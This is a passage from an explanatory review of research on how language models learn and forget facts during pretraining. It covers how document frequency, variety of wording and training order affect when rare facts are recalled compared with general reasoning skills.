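| 0.7 | 22,900 | 16 | 10 |
| 1 | 176,000 | 5.5 | 3 |

After the plateau, average performance depends mostly on the rare people, whom the model learns slowest, so equal frequencies work best. The plateau takes up more of the training when the run is short or there are many people, so the best α for the whole run is higher in those cases.

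In another experiment, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest, or in about 89 biographies each compared with 11. The model was confident and correct about the common people but only about 50% accurate on the others. Further training on the rarer people raised this to nearly 70%. The model could clearly already retrieve facts about people, but it needed more exposures to the rarer ones.

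Changing the frequencies partway through training gives most of both benefits. A model trained first on a subset of people and then on all 128,000 reached 94.9% accuracy. The fact that a smaller group is easier to learn does not fully explain this result, because a model trained on only 83,000 people got 97.7% of their attributes right, which amounts to 63% across the full 128,000.

### Invented answers and damage to stored facts

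The same models began to make up answers at about the time they began to recall real ones. Zucchet and colleagues tested them on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. Soon after the plateau, the models gave these people specific attributes with too much confidence, and predicted the true values worse than a model with no knowledge of individuals would. They were less confident about these people than about those in the training data, so confidence partly separates recall from invention. A model that gives a specific answer about an obscure subject has learned to look up facts, but it may not have learned that one.

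When a pretrained model was trained further, or fine-tuned, on between 1,000 and 16,000 new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people caused greater damage. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

The attention patterns barely changed during this collapse. A tiny network without attention lost its stored associations in much the same way, so the damage probably happens in the feed-forward layers, where new associations overwrite old ones. This forgetting is much more severe than the gradual fading after each exposure in ordinary pretraining. The team suggests that the sudden change of training text is responsible. Mixing a rare document into ordinary text would not cause such a change.

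### Facts that appear in only one wording

A model can fail to answer questions about a fact that appeared hundreds of times in its training. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model on one biography for each of 100,000 invented people, with the sentences always in the same order. After 540 passes through the biographies, the model predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. But after they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, it answered 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. A larger model also failed after 1,350 passes.

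More varied biographies made a very large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in random orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read attributes from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. When the model had trained on only one biography per person, the classifiers could identify the employer almost always at the word just before it, but only about 2% of the time earlier in the text. The model had linked the employer to the preceding text of the biography instead of to the name, and a question supplies only the name. When the model had trained on varied biographies of each person, the classifiers could identify all six attributes before any of them appeared in the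 text.

Wang and colleagues found the same gap without using questions. With one biography per person, their smaller model predicted the first token of an attribute correctly 96% of the time in the original text but only 15% of the time in a new wording. With five biographies per person, it scored about 95% on both.

If a fact appears in only one or two documents, the model may be able to produce it only when continuing text from those documents. Copies of a document add exposures but no new wording. If a document appears only once, the model learns little from it and that gain fades, so forgetting may prevent recall regardless of wording.

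Models can recall rare facts more easily when those facts resemble common ones. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from the WikiBook dataset instead didn't help. The many biographies on the web could therefore help a model recall an obscure person's birthplace, but an unusual technical property might have too few similar facts. Including questions in the pretraining text also helped. When these covered half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Many real training runs include such material, as Olmo 3's annealing phase did.

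Varied presentation also seems to help with more complex knowledge. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that models trained on several different explanations of a subject recalled facts better than models trained for the same number of tokens on repeated copies of the original document.

Large models trained on real text also store facts that they can't readily retrieve, though the failure is less complete. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, had this problem with facts from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled most with questions that gave the answer and asked for the subject, but did no worse on these questions than on others when the format was multiple choice.

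### How far the results apply to natural text

Synthetic biographies state only six kinds of fact and leave out most of what a language model has to learn, so nothing else competes for the model's capacity. When Gu and colleagues mixed similar biographies into web text, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew exponentially or faster as the ratio of other text to biographies increased. So the nearly proportional growth of the plateau in training on biographies alone can't be used to estimate learning times in real pretraining.

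In real pretraining, the mechanisms for recalling common facts seem to form early. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested 160 well-known facts at 40 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, from 20 billion to 838 billion tokens. Accuracy first reached 80% after roughly 100 billion tokens for facts about places, and after roughly 290 billion for facts whose answer is a person's name. These token counts are about 2% and 5% of the length of the Olmo 3 run. The researchers think names took longer because the model has many more prominent people than places to choose from.

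The model had 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention layers. Heads with a general role increased from 94 to 233 and mostly kept that role, while heads that served only particular facts increased from 11 to 99 and often changed roles. This fits the idea that general machinery develops first and specific machinery later. The first checkpoint came too late to show whether there was a plateau before it.

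*LMEnt* covers an earlier stage of training and includes rarer facts. Its 1-billion-parameter model could answer some questions about both rare and common facts at the first test, after about 650 million tokens of Wikipedia, though some of these answers may have been guesses. It then kept gaining and losing facts, with no single moment when recall began. A general plateau could have ended before the first test, or different kinds of fact could have had plateaus at different times, which the averages would hide.

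A general plateau this early would explain little of the delay in learning a fact that appears only a few times in trillions of tokens, because the model would see the fact mostly after the recall machinery had formed. Too few exposures and too little variety in wording are more likely causes. However, Zucchet and colleagues speculate that a new plateau can occur whenever a task needs machinery the model hasn't built. A technical field with unusual notation or relationships might require new machinery, but these experiments cover only biographies and general knowledge.

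## How the number of documents sets whether and when a fact is learned

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly the number of documents about a fact affects whether fully trained models can recall it, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. Later studies examined training checkpoints to see when this number starts to matter. One team changed when a model learned certain facts by moving documents within its training text.

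### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal and colleagues took questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and used name-recognition software to find the main subject of each question and of its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the subjects are Dante Alighieri and Florence. They called a training document relevant if it mentioned both, and counted the relevant documents in 2.1 terabytes of text.

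Many relevant documents don't state the fact. When the team checked one relevant document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it. Even so, the number of relevant documents predicts accuracy much better than the number that mention just the subject or just the answer. For questions with fewer than five relevant documents, those simpler counts had no correlation with accuracy.

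The largest model tested, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At this rate, five times as much similar text would add only about 7 points. Accuracy also depended on model size. Even on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

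Two checks suggest that models miss questions about rare facts because they haven't stored the answers, not because the questions are harder. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models from another family, GPT-Neo, showed roughly the same pattern when the researchers gave them the paragraph containing the answer.

To test whether the documents cause the difference, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency range, removed every document relevant to them, about 30% of C4, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the original model had mostly failed those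 too. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the documents matter for common facts, but it can't show how much a handful of documents contributes. The new model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a small part of the drop.

### What later work confirmed and changed

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms the link between frequency and accuracy in Pythia-12B and other models with public training text. In Pythia-12B, accuracy depended more on how often a person or thing appeared in the training text under any name than on how often the name used in the question appeared. Exposures under different names therefore seem to add up, at least partly.

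Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, controlled how often each fact appeared. They invented 20,000 people and inserted their biographies into ordinary web text, where each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. They chose names and attributes independently of frequency, so facts about the rare people were not inherently harder to learn. A model with about 42 million parameters, trained on 1 billion tokens, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Its recall rose from 20% at about 10 appearances to 80% at about 100.

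The number of exposures a model needs also depends on technical choices such as numerical precision. When Lu and Zhang trained the same model with less precise 4-bit arithmetic, it needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although its loss on ordinary text was only about 2% higher. Rare facts have little effect on average loss, so a developer who tracked only the loss could easily miss the difference in recall.

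Kandpal and colleagues extended BLOOM's trend and estimated that a model would need a quadrillion parameters or more to do well on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The later finding that Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts tested from unpopular Wikipedia pages suggests that this estimate was too pessimistic, though many of those facts may appear in more than 100 documents. Training runs have also grown from hundreds of billions of tokens to many trillions, so they now include more documents about any given obscure subject.

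### Frequency and the way a model represents a relation

Frequency also affects how a model represents facts internally. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as "plays the instrument", which links Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar. A model represents each subject as a long list of numbers, *s*, and computes from it another list, *o*, which determines the answer. This computation is complicated, but for some relations a simple formula comes close to it:

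*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

Here *W* is a table of numbers and *b* is a list of numbers, both the same for every subject in the relation. The researchers estimated them from eight examples. They then used the formula to alter the model's representation of one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer. For example, it would name the guitar as Miles Davis's instrument. If nearly all such edits work, the relation has a good linear representation.

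The success of these edits depended strongly on how often the subjects and objects of a relation appeared together in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was only 0.66 for mentions of the subject and 0.59 for mentions of the object. On average, over 90% of the edits worked once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,100 times in GPT-J, 2,000 times in OLMo 7B and 4,400 times in OLMo 1B. (The paper's abstract swaps the figures for GPT-J and OLMo 7B.)

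In the OLMo models, the threshold was about the same at every stage of training tested, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. In OLMo 7B, a pair that reaches 2,000 joint appearances by the earliest checkpoint has appeared about once every 5 steps, while one that reaches 2,000 only at the last has appeared about once every 200. The total number of appearances therefore seems to matter much more than how quickly they come.

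However, even a pair that appears every 200 steps is common compared with a long-tail fact. The thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't show how many exposures a single fact needs. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the edits worked only 44% of the time. Yet OLMo 7B, given a few examples in the prompt, named the right constellation 84% of the time. A model can evidently recall a fact without a good linear representation of the relation. Merullo and colleagues did not change the training text, and they do not claim that frequency causes these representations to form.

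### How the effect of frequency develops during training

Christoph and colleagues trained all their Wikipedia models on the same text, so differences between them come from the models themselves. They trained a smaller and a larger version of each of four designs. The larger version always did better on facts that occurred fewer than 1,024 times, by 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points. On more frequent facts, it did better in two designs and worse in the other two.

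Larger models consistently did better on the less frequent facts. The paper's conclusion that models perform similarly on frequent facts and differ on rare ones is less reliable and only partly right, because the gap between the best and worst models was 9.3 points on the frequent facts and 6.5 on the rest. Chance may explain much of the larger gap, though, since the overall scores imply that only about 3% of the test facts were frequent.

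Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve for the probability that a model answers correctly about a fact that has occurred *x* times:

probability = 1 − 0.88 ÷ (1 + *x*)^α

α measures how much a model gains from additional occurrences, and ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. For the best model, the curve gives 12% for facts that never occurred, 34% after 10 occurrences, 49% after 100 and 62% after 1,000. The 12% reflects guesses, facts the counting method missed, and help from related text. The curve is too low for frequent facts, on which the models scored 79% to 89%. Still, it shows that recall improves gradually over a wide range of frequencies, with no sharp cut-off that applies to all facts.

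The team tested the models at 42 points during training and grouped facts by how often they had appeared so far. Among the less frequent facts, each group's accuracy levelled off fairly early. A fact that appears 16 times in the first half of training comes up twice as often per step as one that appears 16 times in the whole run, but the models recalled both kinds about equally well. This is further evidence that the total number of appearances matters more than their rate, although the groups contained different facts at different times.

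Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo 7B's recall of 1,197 facts in 12 languages through 400,000 steps of pretraining, or about 1.7 trillion tokens. At 5,000 to 10,000 steps, a fact's frequency in the training data had little connection with whether the model recalled it. By 30,000 steps, or about 125 billion tokens, the correlation between recall and the logarithm of frequency was 0.95, and it was still 0.93 at the end. This makes sense if a model must first develop a general ability to recall facts, and the number of exposures then determines which facts it can recall.

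In English, accuracy reached about 80% after 50,000 steps and then barely changed. The model may have kept learning long-tail facts after that, but they would hardly have affected the score because the English test contained mostly frequent facts.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the document frequency that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it missed. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which classified 82% of facts correctly. That is hardly better than assuming the model recalled every fact, which would be right about 80% of the time. The best cut-off was 12 documents in Spanish and 3,485 in Arabic. These numbers depend heavily on the language and the selection of facts, so they aren't a general estimate of how many documents a model needs to learn a fact.

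In Arabic, the model recalled 209 facts that fell below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to transfer from English, in which the same facts are much more common. Many have few possible answers, such as continents or religions, so some correct answers may have been guesses. But the model represented the Arabic and English versions of a question more similarly for these facts than for the rare facts it missed, which supports transfer. Counting documents in only one language can therefore underestimate the model's exposure to a fact.

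### Moving documents to change when a model learns

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about timing. The experiments used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Because the checkpoints and the exact order of the training text are public, the team could return to a checkpoint, change the text that came next and resume training.

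The researchers counted a fact as first and permanently learned at the checkpoint where the model first answered correctly, as long as it also answered correctly at every later checkpoint tested. They tested the smaller model every 500 steps up to step 10,000, and the larger one every 1,000 steps up to step 30,000. "Permanently" therefore means only until the end of these windows, which cover at most a few per cent of pretraining.

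The researchers then changed the text in stretches of 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 steps for the larger one, in two ways:

- To suppress learning, they chose facts that the model had originally learned by the end of the stretch. They replaced the documents about those facts with unrelated ones.
- To promote learning, they chose facts that the model had originally learned only in the following stretch. They moved documents about those facts into the earlier one.

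The first tests used simple facts, such as a place's location or a person's citizenship, and the models had to choose the answer from a list. When the team removed every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always choosing the most common answer. When the team removed every document that mentioned either one, the models didn't learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case. Moving documents that mentioned both into the earlier stretch of training raised accuracy, but the models still didn't learn some of the facts early.

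The team also used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and from two science question sets, OpenBookQA and SciQ. Many of these questions don't involve a pair of names, so the team used a keyword search method called BM25 to find up to 1,000 documents for each question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Always choosing the most common answer would score between 25% and 28%.

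| Model and test | Learned in this stretch: original text | Learned in this stretch: documents removed | Learned in the next stretch: original text | Learned in the next stretch: documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 21.3 | 29.1 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 20.4 | 47.1 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 14.9 | 34.5 |
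| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 11.9 | 59.4 |

Removing documents lowered accuracy in every case, and adding them raised it. In the larger model, adding documents for only 150 steps raised accuracy on SciQ from 11.9% to 59.4%. A second search method, which compares the meaning of texts, had smaller effects throughout. Using it to add documents for the smaller model made no clear difference on MMLU or OpenBookQA.

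When the model was trained again from the same checkpoint on the original text, it got between 10% and 22% of the questions wrong, even though it had answered all of them correctly the first time. The researchers attribute this to random variation when many processors share the work. Whether a model answers a question correctly at a particular checkpoint is therefore partly a matter of chance, especially for a fact it has only just learned.

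Removing the documents that mentioned both names left much of the learning intact, probably for several reasons. The models had already trained for at least 1,500 steps, so they may have been close to the right answer when the stretch began and needed only a small further gain from any related text. The search looked for exact names, so it missed documents that used other names for the same things. A model might also connect a subject to an answer through several documents, none of which mentions both. And a document about a person may contain clues to that person's nationality without naming the country. Nadkarni and colleagues did not test the effect of earlier exposures, because changing the text from the start of training would have taken too much computing power.

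Removing every document that mentioned either name eliminated all these sources within the stretch, but it also meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. If "Denmark" rarely appears in the training data for a while, the model may become less likely to choose Denmark for any question. Part of the drop may therefore come from the model being less inclined to give certain answers, and only part from missing knowledge of particular people and places.

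The document searches for the multiple-choice questions were also imprecise. In a sample of the matched documents from all the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 judged that only 10% to 61% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and search method. The experiment shows clearly that relevant text makes a model learn a fact sooner, but it probably underestimates the effect of a perfectly chosen set of documents.

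### Why early learning in a short window says little about rare facts

Of the items each model learned within the windows, the smaller model had learned at least 80% by step 4,000 and the larger model by step 3,000. This does not show that models learn nearly all facts, including rare ones, at the very beginning of pretraining.

The percentage excludes facts the models learned after the window or never learned. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a model learns 240 of them by step 3,000 and 60 more by the end of the window. The percentage would be 80%, but the model would have learned only 24% of the test by that step. It might learn hundreds more after the window.

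The tests also favour facts that models learn early. They use well-known subjects and let the model choose from a list, which is easier than producing an answer. Some questions may count as learned because the model guessed correctly at an early checkpoint and kept giving the same answer. The interventions could only use facts with matching documents in the stretch of training data they changed, which excludes most long-tail facts.

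A truly rare fact will usually not have appeared by step 3,000. The varnish fact from the earlier example appears about once every 370,000 steps, so it has less than a 1% chance of appearing in the first 3,000.

### From document frequency to learning time

The simplest way to estimate when a model will learn a fact is to assume that it needs a fixed number of exposures. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, describes a similar idea for vocabulary, in which a learner knows a word after encountering it enough times. Children need fewer encounters per word as they get older. Small language models trained on speech to children showed no such acceleration, and their proportional gain from new text stayed constant. If the same is true of facts, a fixed number of exposures is a reasonable first approximation.

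If a fact needs *N* exposures and gets *r* exposures per billion tokens, the expected learning time in billions of tokens is

learning time = *N* ÷ *r*

Lu and Zhang's experiment suggests a range of 10 to 100 for *N*, though it used a very small model and one kind of fact. The table applies this range to invented facts in a training run of 5.93 trillion tokens, the same length as the run for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. For example, a fact in 500 documents gets 500 ÷ 5,930 = 0.084 exposures per billion tokens, so ten exposures take 10 ÷ 0.084, or about 120 billion tokens.

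| Fact | Documents | Exposures per billion tokens | Tokens for 10 exposures | Tokens for 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The symbol for tungsten | 60,000 | 10 | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| The opening year of a footbridge | 500 | 0.084 | 120 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| The number of bells in a village church | 30 | 0.005 | 2 trillion | 20 trillion |
| The drying time of a floor varnish | 4 | 0.0007 | 15 trillion | 150 trillion |

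The model would learn the tungsten and footbridge facts well before the end of the run. It would learn the church fact only if about 30 exposures were enough, and it would not learn the varnish fact.

These learning times are averages, and actual times vary because the documents come in random order. The learning time typically varies by about 30% in either direction for a fact that needs 10 exposures, and by about 10% for one that needs 100. The estimate is also too early for very common facts. The tungsten fact might appear 10 times within the first billion tokens, before the model can recall facts at all.

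### Total count or rate

The calculation above uses a count rule, which ignores forgetting and assumes that only the total number of exposures matters. Under a rate rule, such as the learnability threshold, a model learns a fact only if exposures come often enough, however long training lasts.

The count rule and the rate rule predict different results if a developer trains ten times longer on the same mix of text. Each fact then appears ten times as often in total, but its rate per billion tokens stays the same. The church fact appears 300 times and the varnish fact 40 times, so under the count rule the model almost certainly learns the first and may learn the second. Under a rate rule that requires at least one exposure every 100 billion tokens, it learns neither, because the church fact appears only once every 200 billion tokens and the varnish fact once every 1.5 trillion.

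The rules also give different predictions for what a model learns in the second half of an ordinary run. If every fact needs 30 exposures, the count rule predicts that the model will learn the facts stated in 30 to 60 documents in the second half. It will already have learned facts stated in more documents, and it won't learn those stated in fewer. Under the rate rule, knowledge of a fact levels off after a limited time, so the second half adds little unless the developer changes the learning rate or the mix of text. Without such a change, a test at the halfway point would show what the final model knows much more accurately than it would under the count rule.

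Much of the evidence fits the count rule, including the stable thresholds for linear representations and the stable accuracy for facts with a given number of appearances. But Merullo and colleagues' thresholds involve pairs that appear at least every few hundred steps, and Christoph and colleagues used a short run on a small body of text. Lu and Zhang's experiment can't separate the rules because all their runs on web text had the same length, so a fact that appeared more often in total also appeared at a higher rate.

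Gu and colleagues found that the count rule holds only at high frequencies. When biographies made up more than 40% of the training text, halving their share roughly doubled the training time, so the model needed about the same number of exposures. Below 40%, the training time grew much faster as the share fell. At 25%, the model took more than 2.9 times as long as expected from the trend at higher shares. Larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also showed a sudden change in recall as the share of biographies increased. These results are evidence for a minimum rate, but not for the idea that forgetting sets it, because the likely reason is limited capacity.

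For a long-tail fact in a large model, learning probably falls between the two rules. The model keeps part of each gain, so more exposures help, but widely spaced ones help less than the count rule predicts. The models in *LMEnt* could help test this. They come in three sizes, each trained for one, two, four or six passes through the same text. Additional passes multiply the number of exposures without changing the rate. If the count rule holds, a fact that appears five times per pass in the six-pass model should be about as easy to recall as one that appears 30 times in the one-pass model. If the rate matters more, the one-pass model should recall its fact much better.

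## Whether rare facts arrive after general reasoning

If a model needs a certain number of exposures to learn a fact, it learns rare facts later than common ones. This does not imply that it learns rare facts later than general reasoning. A model can learn a fact stated in 500 documents long after it learns the capital of France, but still before it can do multi-step arithmetic.

If models learned rare facts after general reasoning, a checkpoint could reason almost as well as the finished model before learning most of the rare facts. A low score on obscure facts at that checkpoint would then not reliably predict the final score.

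Researchers can show fairly easily that models learn rare facts later than common ones, because they can test both with the same kind of question. Comparing rare facts with general reasoning is harder, because recall and reasoning need different tests, and 60% on one doesn't mean the same as 60% on the other.

### An early attempt with RoBERTa

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to find when a model learns different kinds of knowledge within one training run. They retrained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, for just under three passes through 46 billion tokens. They tested about 62 checkpoints and recorded when the model reached 90%, 95% and 97% of its best score on each test.

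The model learned grammar quickly, making 97% of its improvement on one set of language tests in the first fifth of training. Most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of the run to reach the same mark, and some scores fluctuated. The model never learned to do many of the reasoning tests. It did no better than chance at choosing the larger of two objects, though it made some progress on questions about categories.

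The same pattern appeared when the team trained on only Wikipedia, only news or only stories. The choice of text affected factual knowledge more than anything else, and the model trained on stories learned facts very slowly.

These results don't support the idea that models learn reasoning before rare facts, since RoBERTa never learned most of the reasoning. But RoBERTa was tiny by current standards, and the fact tests did not separate rare facts from common ones. The pass marks can also mislead. On one reasoning test, which included items such as whether a chicken "never" or "always" has horns, the model scored highest before any training, so the study's measure counted the task as already learned.

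### Dating single tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the timing of learning in much finer detail. (A different Wang led the study of sentence patterns.) They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of web text, books, papers, mathematics and code in Chinese and English. At each checkpoint, they recorded the loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of test passages.

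The loss on a typical token stayed high for a while, fell over a limited stretch of training, and then stayed low. The team fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to each token's loss:

loss(*t*) ≈ *b* + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(*t* − τ))], where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *t* is the training step, *b* is the loss after the fall, Δ is the size of the fall, and λ is its steepness. The learning time τ is the step at which the loss has fallen halfway. If a token's loss falls from 10 bits to 2, with τ at step 100,000 and λ equal to 0.1 per thousand steps, then the loss is 6 bits at step 100,000 and the middle 80% of the fall takes about 44,000 steps.

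In three runs from different random starting points, the models learned each example token that the team compared at about the same time. Learning times therefore seem to depend mostly on the token and its context, and less on chance.

Learning times varied greatly between tokens and roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. For example, if the number of tokens learned per step fell in inverse proportion to the step number, the model would learn as many tokens between steps 10,000 and 100,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000, although the later stretch is ten times as long.

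This explains how a smooth average loss can hide sudden changes in single tokens. If *p*(τ) is the share of tokens with learning time τ, and *g* is the average rate at which a token's loss falls before and after its learning time, then the average loss falls at this rate:

rate(*t*) ≈ ∫ *p*(τ) *g*(*t* − τ) dτ

The falls had almost the same shape no matter when they happened, so the average curve depended mainly on how many tokens were learned near each step. The team found the same pattern in more than a hundred other runs, including 50 of a model with 290 million parameters on 1 to 35 billion tokens, and 60 of models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. No model with 6 billion parameters was trained on 300 billion tokens.

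### Rare tokens are late, and so is reasoning-heavy text

Wang and colleagues found that, on average, the model learned rarer tokens later, along with tokens it could predict well only from a long stretch of preceding text. It learned tokens in books, papers and general web pages first, then those in mathematics and knowledge-heavy text, then those in reasoning and question-and-answer text, and finally those in code.

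This ordering fits poorly with the claim that rare facts follow reasoning, because the knowledge-heavy text came before the reasoning text, but it isn't direct evidence against the claim. Rare facts don't always contain rare tokens. In "The footbridge opened in 1931", the date is a common token even though the fact is rare. If the passage repeats the date later, the model can copy it, so low loss there doesn't show that the model has stored the fact. The averages for each type of text mix these cases.

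The run was also short, at 300 billion tokens, or about 5% of the length of Olmo 3's. A fact that comes up once every 200 billion tokens would appear in it only once or twice.

A separate experiment shows that difficulty can delay learning even when frequency is equal. The team trained a small model on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. The model learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. The paper suggests this happens because a model can predict any token only once it has learned every pattern the prediction depends on, so the last of those patterns determines when it learns to predict the token. A model may therefore learn a long calculation late because it requires several skills, and a rare fact late because it requires general recall plus one association that hardly ever comes up.

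An experiment on the same arithmetic task suggests how these reasons differ. The researchers resumed training after putting wrong answers in 5% of the examples. When they chose examples of a kind that the original model never learned, the model's progress over the next 10,000 steps hardly changed, so the correct versions had evidently helped it little. By contrast, a model that can already recall facts gains something from nearly every exposure to a new one. More exposures might therefore help a model learn a rare fact sooner at almost any stage of training, but help it learn a reasoning skill sooner only once it has the simpler skills it needs.

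Changing the training data can change when loss falls. In the arithmetic task, the team sampled fewer of the examples the model had already learned and more of those it was about to learn. Loss then fell earlier, but no more steeply. Nadkarni and colleagues likewise found that moving documents changes when a model learns, so any order between facts and reasoning depends partly on the developer's choice of text.

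### Guessing from frequency before comparing

Chan and colleagues studied a task that needs both facts and simple reasoning. To decide whether France or Brazil is larger, a model has to recall something about each country's size and compare the two. As described earlier, models at first tend to choose the country mentioned more often in their training data. The full experiment shows how they move from that habit to the correct answer.

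The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text, with a small share of sentences stating correct comparisons. They then tried to predict each model's answers from how often each country had appeared so far, whether the question named it first or last, and its true size. To find out how much the model relied on each factor, they removed one factor at a time and measured how much worse their predictions became.

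Frequency mattered most at about step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. After that, the models tended to choose whichever country came first, or whichever came last. When comparison sentences made up 0.1% of the text, the models started to compare correctly at around step 2,500. With 0.01% or none, they never did. With 1%, they went almost directly from relying on frequency to comparing correctly.

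The team then chose text in which countries appeared about equally often. When they did this for both the ordinary text and the comparison sentences, the frequency stage nearly disappeared, and correct comparison started earliest. Uneven frequencies in the training text therefore seem to cause the early habit. But the new selection also changed what the text was about, so frequency may not explain the whole effect. With uneven frequencies, the habit never went away completely, and late in training the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common country.

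The same stages appeared in larger models trained on natural text. OLMo 2 32B began to compare countries correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter version after about 1 trillion. The 1-billion and 7-billion versions never did. In this case, a very simple kind of reasoning came late or not at all, even though training text mentions countries millions of times.

The smaller models might have lacked the facts or the ability to compare them. Experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li give some reason to suspect they lacked the ability. Models that could flexibly recall stored facts still struggled to compare or classify them unless they wrote the facts out first. A later part of their series reports that in realistic pretraining, even the simplest two-hop reasoning, which links two facts, only begins to appear in models with 8 billion parameters after 1 trillion tokens.

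### Looking up a stated fact comes early

Models learn some other abilities far sooner. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found that when models answer questions about facts stated in the prompt, they represent each question by the position of the fact it asks about. After "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear," for example, they represent a question about what Bob eats by the position of the second fact, rather than searching for Bob's name.

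To see when this develops, Zhou tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. At each checkpoint, he measured how the model's internal state changed when the question switched from one person to the other, then reversed the order of the facts and measured the change again. The two changes should point in the same direction if the model tracks names and in opposite directions if it tracks positions. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), their similarity was 0.98 after 5 billion tokens and −0.61 after 42 billion.

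So the model had begun to track stated facts by position about 1% of the way through its main pretraining. At that stage, it still answered only about half of the questions correctly, and the pattern across its layers kept changing until the end of training. The date therefore marks the start of an internal mechanism more than the arrival of a finished skill. The model can use this mechanism on facts it hasn't stored, which fits the finding that filtered models can use supplied text about subjects missing from their training.

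### A rough order for simple skills

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing a common timetable in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks, using about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each training run. Some tasks were simple, such as copying a word or changing "run" to "running". Others required naming a country's capital, drawing the conclusion of a one-step argument, or combining two skills, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters.

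Models generally learned to copy first, then to edit words and find facts in a passage. Simple logic came next, followed by simple world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and other complex reasoning. Even very common facts were therefore learned after simple logic but before complex reasoning.

Models learned the tasks in a similar order. With a pass mark of 80% correct, the rank correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task no earlier than the skills it combined. But the knowledge tasks covered facts like capitals and currencies, so the study can't show where long-tail facts would fall in this order.

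### The case that rare facts come later

The best argument that models learn rare facts after general reasoning is that they get more chances to practice the reasoning. Almost every batch of training text gives a model practice in following a sentence, keeping track of who did what, and drawing simple conclusions, but the model encounters a long-tail fact only when one of the few documents containing it comes up.

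The earlier formula for learning time, with its 10 to 100 exposures per fact, puts abilities and facts on the same rough scale. Rearranged for a run of 5,930 billion tokens, it gives the number of documents with which a fact that needs *N* exposures arrives after *t* billion tokens:

documents = *N* × 5,930 ÷ *t*

The table applies this formula to the dates above. A model would probably learn a fact after the ability if the fact appears in fewer documents than the range in the last column, and before it if the fact appears in more.

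| Ability | Model | Tokens when it appears | Documents for a fact to arrive at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking stated facts by position | OLMo 2 7B | 42 billion | 1,400 to 14,000 |
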